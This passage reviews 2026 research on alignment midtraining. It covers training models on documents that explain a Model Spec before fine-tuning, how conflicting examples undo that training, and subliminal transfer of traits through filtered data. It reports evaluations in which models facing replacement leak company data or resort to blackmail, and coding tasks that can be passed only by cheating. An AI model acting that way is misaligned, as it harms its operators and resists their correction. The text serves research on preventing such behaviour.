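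Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reaches a similar view from work on Gemini 3 Flash. It recommends putting the most resources into the critique and rewriting stage and letting the model rewrite the answer from scratch, though the researchers didn't test each stage separately.

They also found that a model can learn the wrong rule from sensible examples. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did. It then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because the examples also fitted the simpler rule of always asking. A hospital model trained only on summaries with a name removed might similarly start removing doctors' names or disease names such as Parkinson's.

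### Reading about the reasons beforehand

Explanations can be given separately from the corrected answers. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) puts them in documents that a model trains on before it is fine-tuned on examples. This stage, called midtraining, follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of general text.

Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. They wrote two Model Specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One favoured cream cheese over Brie because it is affordable, and the other because it is American. They generated documents discussing each Spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

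The copies also differed on other topics. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on documents about America gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. Their Spec on self-preservation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the Spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. In the test, the model manages a company's email, encounters information that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data.

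| Training | Qwen2.5 32B: harmful actions | Qwen3 32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to this result. The advantage of combining them over using conversations with written reasoning was much larger for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, and it shrank as the number of conversations grew. With 80,000 conversations, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents. Training on documents that explain the reasons may therefore help most when a developer has few examples, as is common with hand-made corrections.

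Another experiment compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Three Specs shared the same five rules. One listed the rules alone, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one split them into many smaller rules to match the length of the explained version. Both longer Specs reduced harmful behaviour, so detail helped even without explanations. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations.

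### Conflicting examples and missing rules

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked a stricter question. A model that reads documents praising America may become more pro-American whether or not it ever trains on cheese. To show that the documents changed what the cheese conversations taught, they calculated

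$$(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}),$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value after each kind of training. If the documents add ten points with or without the cheese conversations, the result is zero. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect on Llama was positive for America but not for affordability. Reading about the reasons can therefore change what examples teach, but not reliably in models of this size.

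Their main experiment used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One group of models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter designed to share work fairly, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read the profit documents.

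The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Only the 164 conflicting assignments distinguish the two motives, and they all support the same one. The other 8,028 fit both equally well. This makes the result less strange, but it is still surprising that those 164 had more influence than 190 million tokens of text.

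Minimal repairs could easily produce text that omits a patient's name but still identifies the patient, as when a script replaces the name with "the mayor's wife". If a few such repairs end up in a large dataset, they may undo what the model had learned about privacy from other sources. Nobody has tested this with repaired text.

Explaining the reasons made some difference. Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model with 2% of the fine-tuning conversations changed to contradict the Spec. Harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% if the model had first been trained on the documents, but reached 65% if it hadn't. With 20% of the conversations changed, even the model trained on the documents returned to its original level of harm.

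Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples also transferred poorly. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the assignments demonstrated only five. Models learned those five perfectly with or without the documents. Reading the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

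Training on example programs in an invented programming language made models less likely to use the rules the examples left out. After reading about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four undemonstrated rules in 75% of tests designed to require them. Training on programs that demonstrated four other rules reduced this to 50%, and reduced a smaller Gemma model's rate from 48% to 9%. The models may have learned to write without the missing rules because the programs never used them. Repairs that only remove names carry the same risk of teaching models to do without whatever the repairs don't demonstrate.

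Asking a model about a rule's purpose wouldn't reveal these failures. After the conflicting examples had reversed the charter model's choices, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and still stated a preference for it over profit. Google DeepMind likewise found that models could list the traits in its documents before they reliably acted on them. A developer has to test cases where a rule's purpose and its wording call for different actions.

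### Why OpenAI found little lasting effect

The most discouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, one on a matching set about systems that choose badly, and one on neither. All three then went through reasoning training in mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training.

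On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the difference mostly disappeared, and the versions given either set of documents behaved at least as well as the version given neither. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made safety more prominent to the model, whichever choice the fictional AI made. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the versions did not differ significantly on average.

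The studies differ in what the models read and in how they trained afterwards.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a Model Spec | Conversations that follow the Spec | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | General chat, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Large and lasting |
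| Google DeepMind | Descriptions of Gemini's traits | Conversations showing those traits | Improvement on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter or a profit motive | Choices that fit both | Large, but easily reversed |
| OpenAI | AIs making good or bad choices | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little outside similar questions |

The later training is probably the most important difference. Li and colleagues needed both documents and demonstrations to get their large reductions, and OpenAI's models had no demonstrations of safe behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents and stories followed mainly by general chat.

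The behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushes a model in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Baines and colleagues found that even rewarding the demonstrated choices could weaken the effect. In a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

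The content of the documents is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's documents used fictional dilemmas rather than a Spec, but they also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, and Kutasov and colleagues got good results from stories.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Both OpenAI and Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models would resort to blackmail, and on that test OpenAI's model did behave better after reading about good choices than after reading about bad ones. Their results conflict mainly on tests that Kutasov and colleagues didn't run. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time with the same model.

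It is safer for developers who repair outputs to explain the constraint's purpose in the training answers and make sure that no repair conflicts with it. Documents explaining that purpose can help, but they don't reliably make up for examples that omit it or conflict with it.

### What a small repair leaves behind

The text that a minimal repair keeps may look harmless and still affect a model that trains on it.

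*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mentioned cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes developed a preference for cats and answered questions about its favourite animal with phrases like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model.

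The effect isn't universal. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

These experiments used text that a model had generated in full, so we can only infer that the same thing happens with repaired outputs. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to favour one brand of kettle, and the developer later deletes the brand name from the chatbot's answers and trains the underlying model on the remaining text. The chatbot wrote that text while following the shop's instruction, and it is built on the same model that is being trained, so some of the preference could survive the edit. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated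 Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

The risk is probably lower when a model trains on repairs of its own ordinary answers, because the unedited text mostly reflects habits the model already has. A complete rewrite by a person would keep less of the original. Training only on the edited words, as Yakovleva and colleagues did, might also help, since the model then reads the unedited text but doesn't learn to imitate it.
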